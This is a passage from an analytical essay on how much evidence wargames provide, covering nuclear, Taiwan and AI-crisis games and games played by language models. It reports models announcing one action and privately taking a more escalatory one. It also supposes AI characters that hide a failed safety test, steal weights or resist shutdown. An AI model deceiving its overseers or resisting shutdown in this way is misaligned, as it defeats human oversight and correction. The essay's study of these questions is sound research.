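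Rubel advises ignoring how many times something happened and combining what each game revealed about the problem. One game might expose a gap in command arrangements and another a shortage of some weapon, and both are useful to know even if each appeared only once. In games about an AI crisis, one group might notice that nobody can order a data centre to shut down, and another that two agencies both think they are in charge.

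This advice suits collections of unrelated games, but it would be too strict for runs that organisers designed for comparison. Rubel himself makes an exception for repeated runs of a simple game about command and control, which he accepts can produce valid statistical data. Although the war in such a game is imaginary, the players actually pass messages, misunderstand orders and lose track of events. Applying a finding about how people communicate to the real world therefore requires less extrapolation than applying a finding about who wins.

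### Nuclear weapons in SIGNAL

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, points out that wargames have often been one-offs built for exploration, without rigorous data collection. SIGNAL is an online game designed from the start as an experiment. Reddie and Goldblum used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023) to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as ones with a small explosive yield, make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think these weapons deter attacks, while others fear that leaders would be more willing to use them.

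Three players each run a fictional country, Green, Purple or Orange, for five rounds. They score points for building infrastructure, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, these were all high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six spaces on the map. In another 216 games, the two countries also had low-yield weapons that destroy one space and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Fixed rules decided every result, so no facilitator could influence the outcome.

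The new weapons had no statistically significant effect on whether somebody used a nuclear weapon. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher in games that included the new weapons. Reddie and Goldblum worried that players might attack in the last round because nobody could retaliate, so they repeated the analysis without that round. The increase was then 24%, which was also not significant.

These results show neither that tailored weapons are harmless nor that they are dangerous. The standard error for the full games gives a 95% confidence interval from about 33% lower odds of nuclear use to 57% higher odds, so even 425 games could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. Reddie and Goldblum therefore go a little too far when they write that nuclear use "appears more likely" with tailored weapons present.

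Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a written survey with similar situations. About 64% of respondents with tailored weapons recommended some nuclear use, compared with 33% of those with only high-yield weapons, a highly significant difference. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and when Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer significant. Some respondents may have listed a small nuclear strike among their recommendations without really wanting to launch it.

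SIGNAL also shows how a sample can look larger than it is. Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use once by game, with 425 observations, and once by player, with 850. The estimated effect is identical in both analyses, and the standard error is smaller in the second by a factor of the square root of two, exactly as it would be if every game had been entered twice. With m = 2 and r = 1, the 850 observations are equivalent to 425 independent ones. If this was a mistake, it doesn't change the conclusion, because the effect wasn't significant in either analysis.

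### Cyberattacks in the International Crisis Wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) stayed closer to a traditional wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. In their International Crisis Wargame, 580 players formed 115 teams in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. An equally powerful neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory.

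The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit, a way of breaking into the neighbour's nuclear command system and stopping it from launching. Some teams, also chosen at random, learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. The four groups therefore had only the exploit, only the vulnerability, both or neither. Every team wrote a plan and chose from the same sixteen kinds of action. They then did the same for a more intense scenario, in which the neighbour had invaded and was preparing its nuclear forces.

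None of the 115 teams launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often teams like these would do so is about 2.6%. The limit should probably be a little higher because teams that played on the same day heard the same briefing. If the correlation between same-day teams were 0.05, the 115 teams would provide about as much information as 80 independent teams, and the limit would be 3.7%.

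In the second scenario, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. These included 21% of teams with only the exploit, 11% of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability, and no teams without an exploit. With 115 teams in four groups, the 21% and 11% are probably about six and three teams. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have one is about 1 in 500. This is quite strong evidence that the exploit mattered in this game. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable because it is a difference of only about three teams.

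Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber exploits is more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable to them. Many teams with an exploit wanted to combine it with air or naval attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Teams that were vulnerable but had no exploit tended to become more cautious, although some proposed letting junior commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour cut off their leaders.

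"Overconfidence" may be the wrong word for much of this. Players with the exploit read on a handout that it had "a high probability of success", so they had good reason to rely on it. The handout about the vulnerability used nearly the same words, and Schneider and colleagues consider it significant that players reacted so differently to the two. But a team that believed both handouts completely could have reacted that way too, because a weapon that disarms the enemy makes an attack more attractive, while doubts about whether your own missiles will launch make it less so.

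Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of them put one in their plans anyway. Their handout ruled this out and the designers hadn't expected it, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the rules. The players came to the game believing that cyberattacks of this kind would be available and would work.

To make the teams comparable, the researchers left out an opponent and any ruling on what the plans achieved, so no team had to face retaliation. The exercise was hardly a game by Schelling's definition, which requires at least two separate centres of decision. Green's experiments also suggest that people predict conflicts much better by interacting with the other side than by imagining it. The study is therefore good evidence about what cabinets might plan, but little evidence about how a war would unfold.

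The researchers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. They reasoned that if even an extreme cyber weapon didn't affect players, a realistic one wouldn't either. The weapon did affect them, but this result doesn't show whether a realistic one would.

Schneider's archive *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* records a later series of games that tested other influences on nuclear stability, such as the structure of early warning networks. The subject is still unsettled. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes current understanding of when cyber operations cause nuclear instability as "rife with contradictory suppositions".

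### Why the two nuclear games had such different rates

Reddie and Goldblum's regression implies that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of the SIGNAL games without tailored weapons. In the International Crisis Wargame, the rate was zero in the first scenario and 9% in the second. Both series had enough games to estimate their rates fairly well, so playing more wouldn't make the figures agree.

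The games differ in too many ways to say what caused the gap. A SIGNAL player acted alone, on a map of coloured countries, for points and sometimes for pay, and had up to five rounds to attack. A player in the International Crisis Wargame had to persuade a cabinet, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Deciding in a cabinet is more realistic than deciding alone, but that doesn't make the wargame's 9% the right estimate for a real crisis.

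Neither team claims to have estimated the chance of nuclear war. They asked what difference a weapon makes, and the games may show that even if their rate of nuclear use is unrealistic. But an unrealistic rate can distort the size of the difference. If players use nuclear weapons in nearly every game anyway, a new weapon can't raise the rate much.

An organiser who reports that "60% of our AI games ended in loss of control" has the same problem. Another organiser's equally careful game might end that way 5% of the time, and readers could not tell which figure to believe, however many times each game was run.

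### The Taiwan games

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published the results of 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Players commanded the forces on each side. The organisers set out a base case and changed some of its assumptions in other games, including how well certain missiles worked and what help Taiwan received.

In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. CSIS said the defenders would succeed only if Taiwan's forces kept fighting and the United States joined quickly, used its bases in Japan and had enough long-range missiles to sink the invasion fleet.

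Twenty-four games are few for so many assumptions, and the organisers played some versions only once. The defenders' share of wins also depends on which versions the organisers chose to repeat, so it isn't a probability of winning. The conditions are more useful, because much of the argument for applying them to the world rests on facts that analysts can look up without the games, such as how far the missiles fly, how many the United States owns and how many soldiers a landing ship carries.

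AI games rarely have this kind of support. Designers know roughly how many chips the leading companies own, but not how much faster an AI system would make research, or how likely a superhuman AI is to deceive its developers. They could, however, copy the method of changing one of these assumptions at a time and reporting which endings still occur.

### Two AI games with opposite endings

A player in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises compared their outcomes. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power, and the AIs won easily.

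The player attributed this to China's much weaker bargaining position. The United States has more computing power, so it can expect to win the race if talks fail, and China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first exercise, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China is the cautious power, it has little to offer an American government that would rather keep racing.

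The endings alone are weak evidence for this explanation. If humans win half of all games whichever power is cautious, a win in the American version and a loss in the Chinese one would occur 25% of the time. If humans win 90% of games when the United States is cautious and 10% when China is, the same pair of results would occur 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 3, even if nothing else differed between the two exercises.

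Other conditions also differed between the exercises, or could have. The person playing the AI drew its goals at random, and harmless goals would have made the AI much easier to survive. The second exercise began about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China very little time. One person who discussed the result afterwards thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly. If so, the loss might be due more to one player's choices than to China's position.

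The explanation is better than the evidence from the endings because people can examine it without playing. They can compare the two countries' computing power and ask whether Brazil would really be afraid. The exercises were useful for suggesting the explanation, and more games could test whether players who start from the two positions usually end up where these players did.

### RAND's four runs

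Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency with four different groups and made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The groups were also very different. All 11 people in the fourth run were current or former government officials, while 9 of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

Revising the scenario and bringing in new groups was a sensible way to improve the exercise and hear from more people. But if the fourth group raised a concern that the third had missed, nobody could tell whether the reason was the players' experience, the revised scenario or luck.

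Several concerns came up in all four runs, including who had carried out the attack and how to shut down vulnerable systems. This doesn't show that nearly every group would raise them, because a concern that arises in only 47% of groups would still appear in all four runs about 5% of the time. The shared concerns may also come from the briefing, since every group read much the same scenario.

If RAND wants a wide range of ideas, it doesn't matter much how often each one comes up. In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone networks, so the government would need another way to communicate. One mention is enough for somebody to investigate. Repeating the game helps because it reduces the chance of missing an idea. An idea that occurs to one group in five has a 41% chance of being absent from four runs, but only about a 1% chance with 20.

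Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across "a sufficiently large number of runs" of a single scenario, and perhaps across different scenarios, to judge which policies would be best. They don't say how many runs would be enough. More runs will show reliably what players want, but players may agree on a policy that wouldn't work. To judge whether a policy would work, RAND would need its planned runs with extra capabilities, and a way of scoring the groups that doesn't depend on the facilitator's opinion.

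### A study that organisers could run

The two AI Futures exercises suggest a good question for a larger study: is a pause in AI development easier to reach when the United States is the cautious power than when China is? Organisers could test this with a short six-player game in which each country has a president, a security adviser and the head of its leading AI company.

The two versions would differ only in which players read that their government would rather lose its lead than lose control of AI. These would be the American president and adviser in one version and the Chinese president and adviser in the other. The opening date, each country's computing power, the AI's goals and the rules would be the same in every game. Players wouldn't know how many turns were left, so nobody could plan to cheat on the last one.

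Eight facilitators would each run three games of each version, for a total of 48. This is called a crossed design, and it prevents differences between facilitators from looking like differences between versions. Suppose 80% of one facilitator's games end in a pause when the United States is cautious and 60% when China is, while a stricter facilitator's figures are 40% and 20%. Both find a difference of 20 percentage points. If the first facilitator had run only the games with a cautious United States and the stricter one only those with a cautious China, the difference would have seemed to be 60 points. If they had swapped, pauses would have seemed 20 points more common when China was cautious.

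The main outcome should depend on players' decisions and as little as possible on rulings. A game would count as a success if, after four turns, both governments had signed a pause and neither had secretly ordered its company to break it. Players would write down their orders so that anyone could check the result. Whether humanity survives would be a poor main outcome, because a ruling or a die roll would usually decide it.

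With 24 games of each version, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 70%. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%, it would need about 97 games of each. A result from 24 games that isn't significant would therefore rule out only very large differences, and the organisers should say so before they start.

They should also publish the rules, the definition of success, the number of games and the method of analysis before the first game. RAND's practice of improving the scenario as it goes would be fine in a few trial games, but after that the organisers would have to keep the scenario fixed, even if they thought of an improvement.

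The results would be much more informative if people predicted them first. Before play, the facilitators, the players and perhaps 30 specialists who had only read the materials would each estimate how many games of each version would end in a pause. If the specialists were about right, the organisers could have learned nearly as much by asking them. If the specialists expected no difference between the versions and the games produced a large one, the negotiation records might contain something that people miss when they only read about the situation.

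Suppose 17 of the 24 games succeed when the United States is cautious and 7 of 24 when China is. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 16 to 67 percentage points, so which country is cautious would clearly matter in the game. The organisers would then look for the reason. If Chinese players usually accepted an American offer because they expected to lose the race, the result would apply to the real world as long as China's leaders also expect to lose. If American players usually rejected Chinese offers as a trick, the organisers would want to repeat some games with experienced diplomats, because amateurs may be more or less suspicious than diplomats are.

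Even a clear result would be evidence about only one step, from a cautious government to an agreement. An analyst could use it to revise the probability of that step, but not the probability that either government becomes cautious or that a pause would prevent a catastrophe.

The study would need 288 players for about three hours each, half as many people as took part in the International Crisis Wargame. Finding them could still be the hardest part. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that the game had an audience in the thousands, yet people complained of waiting several minutes because three players were seldom online at once. Team members went on "play duty", joining whenever they got an automatic message that someone was waiting.

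Filling empty seats with team members would be risky in an experiment. A team member who plays in 20 games makes those games more alike, and also knows what the researchers hope to find. Organisers of an AI study would do better to schedule sessions in advance, pay people to come and have a few reserve players. They could avoid most of this work by having language models play the game, if the models' choices helped predict what people would do.

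## Whether games played by language models add evidence

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can finish a game in minutes and begin the next with no memory of it. Perla's objection to repeating a wargame, that the players remember the first one, therefore doesn't apply. An organiser who could gather people for 20 games might run 1,000 with models. But the results are evidence about how governments would act only if the models' choices depend on the same things as governments' choices.

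### How a model plays a game and rules on moves

Snow Globe is a program that uses language models to play open-ended games, in which players can try anything they can put into words. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, built it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the program.

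The organiser writes a scenario and a short description of each character. The program puts these into a prompt (the text a model responds to), and the model's response is the character's move. A model acting as facilitator then receives the moves and writes what happens next, and may add an unexpected event. Its account goes into the next round of prompts. People can take over any of these jobs.

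In the invented game set in 2029, a language model would generate the order to steal the weights from one prompt, the rival company's security budget from another, and the ruling on whether the theft worked from a third. The ruling would be as circular as a human facilitator's, because the theft would tend to succeed if the model's training text made success sound credible.

Models often make things up, which is a fault in most uses. Brennan and colleagues consider it a benefit in games, because a facilitator has to produce unplanned events that still make sense in the story. This is a good argument for using models to explore, but it is also a reason for caution about treating their games as evidence, since a model can make an impossible theft sound as credible as a feasible one.

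Language models have assisted human facilitators at the US Army War College. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, War Room, 2025) describes a three-day teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Student teams write plans, and the teachers give both plans to a model, which looks for points where they conflict and recommends an outcome. The model also writes a timeline and an intelligence report for each team.

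When the plans led to large-scale combat, the teachers decided the outcome and the model supplied the losses. In one report, a landing force lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades. The model added this figure as detail to a decision the teachers had already made, although it looks like the result of a calculation.

The teachers hadn't told the model how to judge the plans. It judged them on how well they balanced risk and decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and handled allies. Spahr and colleagues say these criteria roughly match the college's curriculum, which isn't surprising, because the teachers had told the model to rely on course material first. A plan that followed the curriculum would probably do well whether or not the curriculum was right about war. This may be fine for a course, but it makes the outcomes very weak evidence about Taiwan.

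### Models and experts in the same game

Giving models and people the same game is one way to test whether models can stand in for people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 people from military, intelligence, government and academic backgrounds. In 48 teams, they advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They had 21 possible actions across these two moves.

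The researchers ran the same game with three OpenAI models, simulating 80 games for each set-up. In each game, a single model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its decisions. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams' frequency on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The two more capable models matched people less often than GPT-3.5 did, so organisers can't assume that better models will play more like humans.

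A "match" here means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. If half the human teams chose an action, a model's rate could have differed by roughly 18 percentage points without the difference being significant in samples of this size.

The models reached decisions in a less human way. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and telling the models that the players had to argue didn't help. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath didn't significantly change the choices either. A thousand simulated teams may therefore vary much less than 48 real ones.

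Snow Globe had more success with personalities. In an early trial with a small model, Mistral 7B, characters meant to differ behaved surprisingly alike, but in a later game with GPT-4o they responded differently from one another. One possible reason Snow Globe did better is that each character was a separate assistant answering a person, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had one model write everyone's lines.

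Longer simulated discussions made the models' choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to push GPT-4o past them. The researchers chose the discussion length for their final comparison after seeing these results, so some of the agreement between the models and the human teams may come from tuning the set-up to this game.

The models matched the human teams more closely on how changes to the game affected choices. China's reaction to the misfire affected what the human teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the same pattern, while GPT-3.5's choices also changed with the crew's training. This modestly supports using models to study how changing a game affects what players do, even if the models get the frequencies wrong.

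These models are now old, and an organiser would need to repeat the comparison with whichever model she planned to use.

### A thousand runs with the same bias

Suppose that real governments in State B's position would order the theft of model weights 30% of the time, though nobody knows this figure. A language model playing State B orders it 70% of the time, perhaps because its training text contains more stories about spying than about governments that decided not to act.

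The model orders a theft in 700 of 1,000 runs. The 95% confidence interval, about 67% to 73%, accurately estimates how often this model orders a theft under this prompt and these rules. The rate for governments is less than half as high.

Suppose an organiser also runs 20 games with people who choose as real governments would, and sees six thefts. Her interval runs from about 15% to 52%, which is much wider but contains the right answer.

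The typical error of an estimate from n independent runs is

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate in the game and the bias is the gap between that rate and the real one. With a bias of 40 percentage points, the typical error is about 43 points after 10 runs, 40.3 after 100 and 40.0 after 1,000. Twenty games with human players whose bias was 10 points would have a typical error of only about 15 points, so they would be more accurate than any number of runs with the model.

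Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, just as using more facilitators increases the effective sample size. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share a bias.

The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation, even when this contradicted the character it was playing. Someone who ran the game a thousand times with it might have concluded that crises usually end in talks. In a different game, other models used nuclear weapons almost every time.

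### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more extreme option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game.

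Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

The 95% figure is a share of games, and each game gave the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon, with about 31 individual choices on average. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would contain at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calculates from Payne's data that even the most aggressive model chose options at this level or above in at most 11% of its actions. Payne's category also includes two options that threaten a strategic attack, so the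 95% figure may slightly overstate how many games involved actual use.

Payne's rules made escalation more likely in another way. When a model chose an option at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with something up to three steps more extreme. At 10%, a model that made ten such choices would have a 65% chance of at least one accident. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, according to the LessWrong post. Real accidents can also weaken an attack, for example if an order never arrives or a missile fails, but accidents in the game could only make a choice more extreme.

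Of the three all-out wars, Gemini chose one deliberately and the other two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rules turned both into attacks on cities. Payne states this clearly, but also cites these two wars as a sign that GPT-5.2 was "willing" to go that far, which doesn't follow.

The models' refusal to concede, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a cautious player and a reckless one could both have refused under these rules. A model that conceded would lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. Several scenarios included a warning that backing down would be disastrous, and one included a statement that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. A senior RAND researcher questioned whether the simulation's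 design encouraged escalation, according to *AI Goes Nuclear*, a news report on the study.

Deadlines may have changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. If its wins and losses had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of losing all four open-ended ones would be about 3%. Its typical highest level of escalation also rose sharply with deadlines, from deploying tactical weapons to threatening cities. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios, including the one that urged a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

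Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and thinks models could eventually play thousands if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Calibration could be difficult. Suppose researchers compared GPT-5.2 with people in open-ended games, found it too cautious and adjusted its results to be less cautious. If people reacted less strongly to deadlines than GPT-5.2 did, the adjustment would make its results less accurate in games with deadlines.

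### Models that have read the history

Dunnigan advised checking whether a wargame can predict the past. Language models make this easy to attempt, and In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises. But a model's training data may already include how those crises ended.

Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 historical crises and gives the right outcome for 95% of them, but is right about only 40% of those it doesn't recognise. Its overall score is 73%. For a new crisis, which the model can't recognise, 40% is a better estimate of its accuracy than 73%.

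Changing the names may not be enough to hide which leaders a game is based on. Payne's State Alpha has a young, Harvard-educated president, and the leader of State Beta is a party veteran from a humble background with a taste for dramatic gestures. Anyone who has read about Kennedy and Khrushchev could recognise them, and the models' training data certainly covers both. A fairer test would use crises that began after the training data ended, and record the model's predictions before those crises were over.

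Payne rejects the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models, because the three behaved very differently from one another with the same briefing. This shows that the setting didn't determine everything, but it could still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne says that the models' training data includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

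The same problem affects Payne's claim that the games support theories of nuclear strategy. The models wrote about credibility much as Schelling did, and described escalation as a ladder, as the strategist Herman Kahn did. Their training data probably included both men's work, and the list of options in the games was adapted from Kahn's ladder. The models could easily have reasoned this way even if real leaders don't, so their reasoning is poor evidence that the theories are right about people.

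AI strategy games face a newer version of this problem. A recent model was probably trained on *AI 2027* or discussions of it, as well as reports on other AI games. If it plays State B and steals the leading company's weights, it may be repeating a plot from its training data. An organiser could test this by removing the reason for theft, perhaps by letting State B buy access to the company's model cheaply. If the model playing State B still steals the weights, the story is probably influencing it more than the situation is.

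### Cheap tests and overlooked moves

Language models are most useful for testing how sensitive a game's outcomes are to its rules. The six-player study of a pause in AI development would need 1,164 people to reliably detect a difference between 40% and 60%. With models, an organiser could run a study of that size for each of a dozen rules, then use human players to test the two or three rules that had the largest effect.

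Payne has published the code, so other researchers could rerun the games without accidents, with accidents in both directions, or with some reward for concessions. If nuclear use fell from 95% of games to 30%, readers would know how much of the original figure came from the rules.

A test like this sometimes reveals a problem with the instructions. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because the first priority was to protect American lives. An organiser who saw this might check whether human players read the briefing the same way.

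Tests with models can help organisers decide what to try first, but a rule that has no effect on models could still affect people. For example, the optional question in Intelligence Rising about whether a team will secretly break a treaty might tempt a person who hadn't thought of cheating, but make no difference to a model that considers cheating every turn.

Organisers can also use models to find moves they have missed. With 300 runs, they would have a 95% chance of seeing an idea that has a 1% chance of appearing in each run. Bias in the models matters much less for this use, because a specialist can judge whether a move would work regardless of its source.

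There is a little evidence that people find such suggestions useful. In April 2025, six people played a game in which each had a Snow Globe assistant. Brennan and colleagues report that three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people answered and three said yes. The survey didn't establish whether the suggestions were good, or whether a human colleague would have made them too.

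Sorting the moves would take most of the effort. If 300 runs produced 5,000 moves, specialists would need some way to remove the repetitions and the nonsense. The list would still lack any moves that the model never generates, and more runs wouldn't add them.

### When the role is itself an AI system

AI strategy games often include AI systems as characters. A language model may suit these roles better than a person who has half an hour to imagine being a superhuman AI. If the character hides a failed safety test from its company, an AI system has produced that deception, and nobody needs to argue that the player resembles a real official.

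In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's low-level actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time. At higher levels, including nuclear use, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions, so it matters to them that a model can behave this way.

But the models were playing human leaders, not AI advisers. The briefing called State Beta's leader unpredictable and prone to bravado. Gemini then wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style and its unpredictability were deliberate tools. Payne presents this as part of Gemini's strategic personality, but some of it repeats the briefing. To get direct evidence about an AI adviser, organisers would have to give the model that job, with the documents and instructions a real adviser would have, and leave a person free to reject its advice.

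The evidence also applies only to the model versions tested. Payne expected newer models to replace them soon, and they have. Some tendencies may last longer. In an earlier tournament with almost 32,000 decisions about whether to cooperate, Payne and a colleague found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's highly cooperative. Gemini and GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the open-ended nuclear games, but GPT-5.2's behaviour in games with deadlines shows that such a reputation can be badly misleading.

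A model may also act differently in a fictional crisis than in real work, where it has access to actual computers. Records of real incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, are better evidence of what AI agents do with that access, though game organisers can't choose the conditions of an incident or repeat it.

Games about the 2030s require the most extrapolation, because a current model has to stand in for a future one. Suppose a current model plays a company's AI in 1,000 independent runs and accepts being shut down every time. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it would resist in less than about 0.3% of such runs. A system built in 2031 might have different training, far greater abilities and a better understanding of when someone is testing it. The 0.3% limit wouldn't apply to that system, and more runs of the current model wouldn't fix this.
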